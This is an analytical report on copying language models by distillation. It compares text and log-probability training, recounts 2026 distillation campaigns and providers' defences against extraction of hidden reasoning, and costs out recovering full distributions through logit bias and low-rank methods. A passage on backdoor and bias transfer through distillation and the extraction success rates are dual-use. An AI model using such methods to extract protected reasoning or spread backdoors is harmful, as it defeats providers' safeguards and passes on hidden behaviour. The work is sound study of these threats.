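An experimenter could measure how much log-probabilities add to the text alone by training three copies of one student on the same teacher-written answers. One copy would learn from only the emitted tokens, another from those tokens and the top 20 log-probabilities at each position, and the last from the full distributions. All three would train for the same number of steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The student should come from a different base model than the teacher, as it would in a real case of copying.

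The experiment should vary the number of teacher answers, because log-probabilities mainly reduce how much data the copier needs. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that training on emitted tokens can produce a different student from training on full distributions when the data are finite or the student's capacity is limited. The probabilities may help a copier a lot if it has a hundred answers but little if it has a million.

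The experiment should also score students on sampled answers as well as greedy ones, because greedy decoding hides a distorted tail.

Nie and colleagues came closest to such a test with the combined run in the last row of the table. It scored 45.7%, against 43.0% for text alone, a difference of about 14 problems out of 500. A single score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Likewise, the 103% recovery means only that the student was about as good as the teacher.

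The combined run was not designed to settle this question. Its training data added WikiText to the GSM8K solutions, so the logits probably did not come from the solutions alone. Text alone had already recovered 96%, which left almost no room for improvement. A more informative test would use 50 or 200 solutions instead of 2,000, with log-probabilities for every step of those solutions.

### Other comparisons

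An appendix to *Inherited or Learned?* compares logit distillation with training on the teacher's text, but it measures the transfer of a backdoor rather than a skill. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only after a particular trigger. On the paper's scale, the effect in Qwen students was 0.513 after logit distillation, 0.398 after training on the teacher's text and 0.013 without a teacher. In Llama students, the values were 0.190, 0.108 and 0.030. After subtracting the no-teacher value, training on text transferred 77% as much of the effect as logit distillation in Qwen and 49% as much in Llama.

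The text-only student showed a weaker effect in all six pairs of runs, and in five of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The logits therefore carried information that the text did not, or carried it more efficiently. They may help transfer a backdoor more than they help transfer ordinary skills, because a backdoor can change the teacher's probabilities even where the emitted text looks normal.

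*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found a smaller difference. The researchers implanted a bias in a teacher and trained students on either its text or its top 128 logits. Training on logits increased the rate of biased responses, but the largest increase for any type of bias was only 4.2%.

Other experiments compare only top-k and full logits. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which describes a training method for a Thai language model, tested both in on-policy distillation, starting from the same fine-tuned student. The average score was 43.94 with full logits and 42.81 with top-k. The two were about equal on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions with a single correct answer. The largest gap was on Thai code-switching, the mixing of Thai with other languages. The researchers attribute this gap to rare tokens, which full logits help the student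 handle when it samples its answers.

In *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), the student was a copy of the teacher compressed by storing its weights less precisely, and distillation was used to repair the damage. Keeping the top 128, 512 or 1,024 logits instead of all of them changed the average score on seven question-answering tests by at most 0.2 points. The choice of training text mattered far more. For the Phi-4-mini model, switching from web text to code raised the score on a programming test from 17.7% to 32.9%, while scores for different values of $k$ ranged only from 16.5% to 18.9%. Text with written-out reasoning raised the GSM8K score from 45.3% to 63.3%. A compressed model still has most of its skills, so this experiment cannot show how well a new model would learn from 128 logits, but the large effect of the training text is consistent with the results on GSM8K.

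According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and the second scored 71.8%. Without the student's score before training, we can't calculate what share of the teacher's skill each one gained. But the 8.6-point difference between them is large compared with most of the differences between top-k and full logits.

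OpenAI found the same ordering for programming and defensive security tasks. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students given the exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries.

### What copiers sought in 2026

The known campaigns against commercial models sought large amounts of text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 8,000 times the 2,000 solutions that taught a small model school mathematics, but the companies sought a much wider range of skills.

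| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grades for use in reinforcement learning, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

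Anthropic says that Moonshot later tried to obtain Claude's reasoning specifically. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies.

Other providers reported smaller numbers. Google counted more than 100,000 requests in a single campaign against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models.

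OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July 2026 and targeted its models' normally hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this link and was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

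Anthropic's February post does not mention log-probabilities. This is only weak evidence that they have little value to someone copying a model, because the most capable models often do not return them. Text is also easier to use when the teacher and student have different vocabularies, and it can serve purposes other than imitation, such as grading the student's answers or writing new exercises.

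How much a lab gains from such data is uncertain. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits "very jagged". They can be large for a skill the lab has not yet built its own training process for, but most distillation uses a model to clean up and improve existing data. The number of exchanges alone is therefore not a measure of how much of a student's ability came from the teacher.

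### How the companies responded

The defences OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 focus on reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists distillation from reasoning text among the most urgent forms of the problem. Reasoning text gives a student model the intermediate steps, which the students trained only on GSM8K questions lacked.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that its new measures had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. The company limits who can edit or transfer a conversation that contains protected reasoning, and it uses classifiers to detect and block attempts to extract that reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, have had to pay for blocked requests. Anthropic reports that the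 classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei. The API now checks what the model sends to external tools for leaked reasoning and discards earlier reasoning if the user changes the messages that preceded it.

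These figures are hard to compare or extrapolate. OpenAI's success rate applies to the attempts in its own test, and a new kind of attempt might succeed more often. Anthropic's reduction depends on knowing how much distillers collected before and after, and the count would miss any campaign that escaped detection. Neither figure measures how much worse the resulting student models are.

The defences also have drawbacks. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and gave up what it called meaningful revenue. Some developers had to change programs that edit earlier parts of a conversation. O'Shei objects to hiding reasoning at all, because customers pay for those tokens and need them to supervise agents. The written reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and customers who can't read it may notice only after the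 agent has done damage.

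## What held weights provide that log-probability queries do not

Someone who holds a model's weights can distil from it without a provider's restrictions. An API that offers both log-probabilities and logit bias is arguably as good as the weights, because students learn better from fuller teacher distributions and logit bias lets a user recover the full distribution at any position.

In only some experiments do students learn better from the full vocabulary than from a few top tokens, and NVIDIA's students did as well with 15 tokens. Until March 2024, logit bias affected the log-probabilities that OpenAI's API reported. Recovering a full distribution now takes about 15 times as many queries.

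The conclusion would not follow even if both premises held, because a training set needs millions of distributions rather than one, and the weights reveal more than next-token distributions.

### The query bill for a million positions

Suppose a copier wants the teacher's full distribution at a million positions. The teacher has a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, and its API returns the top 5 log-probabilities after adding the bias. The reference-token method takes 25,000 calls per position, so a million positions take 25 billion calls.

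After about 100 million calls to find the model image, the method of Finlayson and colleagues reduces the number of calls needed per position to 1,024.

A trainer who holds the teacher's weights can compute the logits at every position of a finished text in a single forward pass, because a language model's prediction for each token depends only on the tokens before it.

| Source of the distributions | Preparation | Each position | One million positions |
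|---|---|---|---|
| API, reference-token method | None | 25,000 calls | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ calls |
| API, with the model image | 10⁸ calls | 1,024 calls | 10⁹ calls |
| Held weights, texts of 1,000 tokens | None | A thousandth of a forward pass | 1,000 forward passes |

Even the API method that uses fewer calls needs a million of them to match one forward pass through held weights. Nearly all of those calls recover the tail of the distribution. If the copier needs only the top 5 log-probabilities at each position of the teacher's own text, a thousand calls that each return a 1,000-token reply are enough, the same as the number of forward passes.

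Some training methods also need very little of the distribution. The simplest form of on-policy distillation uses only the teacher's log-probability for the token the student wrote at each position. A copier could get it with two calls, one without bias to find the top token's log-probability and one that promotes the student's token into the top 5. A million positions would take two million calls instead of a billion. The cost of the queries is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an API can replace full-logit distillation, but a weaker objection to the claim that an API is good enough for a copier.

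### Signals that come only with the weights

Some of what the weights provide has a partial substitute in an API with log-probabilities and logit bias.

| Signal | Use in distillation | Closest substitute through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors and attention patterns in every layer | Extra targets that guide the student's internal computation | The last hidden vector, up to the unknown matrix G |
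| Scores for any text | Correcting the student's own answers, or scoring text by other people | At least one call per position, if the API can continue a supplied text |
| Distributions over hidden reasoning | Teaching the intermediate steps | None |
| Unfiltered, unrounded values | Keeping rare tokens that the student needs | Logit bias, unless the provider blocks the token |
| Logits at any temperature | Giving more weight to unlikely tokens | Calculation from a fully recovered distribution |

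#### Hidden states and attention

To train on hidden states, the trainer pairs a layer of the student with a layer of the teacher and penalises the distance between their vectors. If $g_T$ is the teacher's vector and $g_S$ the student's, a simple loss is

$$\lVert A g_S - g_T \rVert^2$$

The two vectors may have different lengths, so the trainer learns the matrix $A$ together with the student. Attention patterns can also serve as targets. They record how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, so they show the student where in the text the teacher found its information.

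The last hidden vector adds little to full logits, because someone who knows $W$ can normally calculate the vector from the logits. Earlier layers contain further information, because many different computations can lead to the same last vector. For the same reason, a student can match the teacher's output without matching its earlier layers. Two networks can even have quite different last hidden vectors and identical logits, as the ambiguity in $G$ shows. A student with fewer layers may even do better with its own intermediate steps than by imitating the teacher's.

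Large distillation projects in 2025 and 2026 suggest that matching hidden states is not essential. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and DeepSeek all held their teachers' weights, and their reports describe training students on output probabilities. DeepSeek stored the last hidden vector, but only as a compact way to recompute the logits. This evidence is indirect, since measuring the benefit of hidden-state targets would require comparing students trained with and without them. The developers may also have avoided these targets to save space. The small Qwen3 model that Nie and colleagues used has 28 layers with 1,024 numbers each, so storing one vector per layer at two bytes per number takes about 57 kilobytes per position, compared with 120 bytes for the top 20 tokens.

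Held weights can also initialize the student, as in the experiments on repairing compressed models. The student then starts training with most of the teacher's skills, which no set of API replies can provide.

#### Other people's text, hidden reasoning and temperature

A trainer with the weights can score a student's 500-token answer in one forward pass, but a user of a commercial API normally needs at least 500 calls.

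Logit bias does not help with hidden reasoning. If a model writes 2,000 hidden tokens and then a 100-token answer, the API returns log-probabilities for at most 5% of the positions. The user cannot query the hidden positions because each depends on earlier hidden text. Anthropic's test of full reasoning against summaries suggests that the hidden positions are valuable, although it compared texts rather than probabilities.

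Unfiltered values matter mainly for tokens with a special function, such as the one that closes a model's reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers could add that token to every target because they had the weights. Rounding matters less for distillation.

Recomputing a model's distribution at a different temperature requires the probabilities of all tokens, not only the top $k$. In the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, the top five have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, and the others share 0.06. At a temperature of 2, each token's probability becomes proportional to the square root of its original value, which increases the tail's share more when the tail is spread over many tokens. If three hidden tokens share the 0.06 equally, the tail has 19% of the probability at this temperature. If all 99,995 share it equally, the tail has 98%. A trainer who sees only the top five log-probabilities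 cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Low-rank structure across prompts

The query count is based on the copier recovering every distribution separately. If a model's distributions after different prompts are closely related, the copier could measure some of them and calculate the rest. This is the best argument that queries can replace the weights, and both experiments and a theorem support it.

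*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies an "extended logit matrix." Each row corresponds to a history, such as a prompt. Each column corresponds to a future (text that could follow the history) paired with one possible next token. The entry is that token's log-probability after the history and the future, minus the average log-probability across the vocabulary at that point.

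Here is part of such a matrix, with invented numbers. The future is empty in the first two columns and is the word "old" in the last two.

| History | mat | sofa | old, then mat | old, then sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat sat on the | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| The guest sat on the | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| The child sat on the | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The third row is the average of the other two, so the matrix has rank 2. A user who knew the first two rows could find this relationship from the columns for "mat" and "sofa" alone. They could then fill in the rest of the third row without querying the model with "The child sat on the old".

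The output projection matrix guarantees a rank of at most $h$ when the future is empty. It gives no useful limit for longer futures, because the network computes a new hidden vector for every combination of history and future. For example, the last layer does not force the child's row to remain an average after the word "old".

#### The experiments

Golowich, Liu and Shetty computed parts of this matrix for five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of OLMo and one model each from the Llama, Gemma and Mamba families. Mamba is not a transformer, so including it tests whether the structure depends on the transformer architecture. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, cut from Wikipedia articles and other texts.

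With a vocabulary of 100,000, the full matrix for these texts would have 10 trillion entries. The researchers therefore kept only the 50 tokens per future to which the model assigned the highest probability given that future alone. They got similar results with 200 tokens and with 50 chosen at random.

The singular values of the matrix fell slowly, with the $i$-th value roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The squared error of the best rank-$r$ approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values after the $r$-th. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, this sum converges, so a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes. If $\alpha$ is below 1/2, the required rank grows with the matrix, which in principle has a row for every possible text.

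The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.536 for OLMo-7B and slightly above 1/2 for most of the other trained models, but 0.374 for OLMo-1B before training. The structure therefore seems to come from training rather than from the network's design. The exponents changed little as the matrix grew, but applying them to all possible texts is still an extrapolation.

The researchers then used the structure to continue a prompt without showing the model that prompt during generation. They expressed the prompt's row as a weighted combination of the rows for 40,000 other histories. To choose each new token, they appended the text generated so far to each of those histories, combined the resulting logits with the same weights and applied the softmax.

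This worked to some extent even when the histories were nonsense made by shuffling tokens between texts. One target prompt described a radio station in Oklahoma, and a continuation had the station broadcasting to Tulsa. Over 15 tokens, the method stayed closer to the model's true distribution than either an earlier checkpoint or the same model given only the last five tokens.

The procedure is, however, an inefficient way to copy a model. Each new token requires logits from 40,000 histories, while a single query with the real prompt would give the exact distribution. To find the weights, the researchers also had to query the real prompt with 10,000 different futures. They expect another model could supply the weights, because different models showed similar relationships between histories, but they left this to future work.

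### Learning a model from queries

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that a user can learn an entire model if its matrix is close enough to low rank. The number of queries grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the texts and the desired precision, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

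The result requires queries. Even a model of rank 2 can generate random bits and then a final bit that indicates, with occasional errors, whether a secret subset of them has an odd or even sum. Researchers widely believe that finding this subset from samples alone is intractable. This worst case does not imply that text distillation fails on ordinary language, but it shows that access to logits makes some models feasible to learn.

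The algorithm maintains a set of test futures for each position and repeats three steps:

1. It samples many texts from the teacher and picks basis histories. Almost every other sampled row must be a combination of these, with coefficients between −2 and 2.
2. It samples new texts and works out how to express their histories through the basis, using only the test futures.
3. It checks whether the same combinations predict the logits for the rest of each new text. If one fails, the algorithm adds the future that exposed the error to the test set and starts again.

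A matrix of rank $d$ has only $d$ independent directions in which a prediction can be wrong, so the check can fail only about $d$ times per position, up to a logarithmic factor. Once every check passes, the stored logits are enough to generate text without the teacher.

The second step has to solve for the coefficients at all positions together. If the algorithm updated them from one token to the next, they could grow by a factor of about $d$ each time, and small errors would soon overwhelm the result.

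#### From polynomial to practical

For texts of $T$ tokens and a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ between the copy and the teacher, the main theorem allows a number of queries on the order of

$$\frac{T^{13}\, d^4\, V^4}{\varepsilon^4}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With 100-token texts, a rank of 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is $10^{58}$. An earlier theorem in the paper has $V$ to the first power instead of the fourth, which would still give $10^{43}$. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may need far fewer queries in practice. But the theorem itself gives no reason to think that copying a commercial model this way is affordable.

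Real models are also much further from low rank than required. The average error of the rank-$d$ approximation must be below about $d^{-9.5}$, and longer texts and larger vocabularies lower this limit further. In measurements on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the error fell only as $d^{-0.1}$. At rank 100, $d^{-9.5}$ is $10^{-19}$, while $d^{-0.1}$ is 0.63. At the measured rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times the rank. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap and ask whether a better algorithm could close it.

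They also ran a simplified version of their algorithm on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The copy had a rank of 4,000 and wrote mostly grammatical sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The method can evidently learn something about a real model, but this result is far from reproducing a useful one.

#### Why top-k output does not fill the matrix

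The theorem assumes that the user can submit any token sequence and receive log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Golowich and colleagues describe this as the access that common APIs provide, but Nie and colleagues point out that most production APIs return only the top $k$.

The missing values are a problem because each column of the matrix must represent the same token in every row. Suppose an API returns the top 2 tokens, and after "The guest sat on the" these are "sofa" and "chair". The entry for "mat" is missing from that row, although it was visible after "The cat sat on the". Each row has different gaps, so the user cannot compare complete rows or test whether one is a combination of others. The user also cannot compute the average that the method subtracts from each entry, because all 100,000 tokens count equally towards it and 20 visible tokens are only 0.02% of them.

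A low-rank matrix can sometimes be completed from a fraction of its entries, which would be a way around this. But top-$k$ output is a poor sample because it includes an entry only when the token is likely. Columns for tokens that rarely reach the top $k$ would be almost empty, and the theorem does not cover this case.

Logit bias could recover the missing log-probabilities if the returned values reflected the bias. Each query in the theorem would then take 25,000 calls to a top-5 API, or about 1,024 once the user knew the model image. The theorem allows small errors in the logits, so the OpenAI API of early 2024 could in principle have met its access assumption, but the current API does not.

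Golowich and colleagues also consider users who see only sampled tokens. If every centred logit is between −10 and 10, the guaranteed minimum probability of a token is $e^{-20}/V$, or about 2 in 100 trillion for a vocabulary of 100,000, which is far too small to estimate by counting samples. If the API allows a temperature of 10, the logits shrink to between −1 and 1, and the guaranteed minimum rises to about one in 740,000. The user can then estimate the logits and multiply them by 10, although this also multiplies the errors. An API that limits the temperature to 2 would only let the user halve the logits. The researchers left open whether a user can learn such models efficiently from ordinary samples.

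Even with full access, the guarantee covers only average error over texts the teacher would write. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a certain kind of proof. A copy that got all of those texts wrong could still be within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the teacher. A copier who wanted that skill would have to apply the method to the teacher's answers to such problems and pay for another set of queries.
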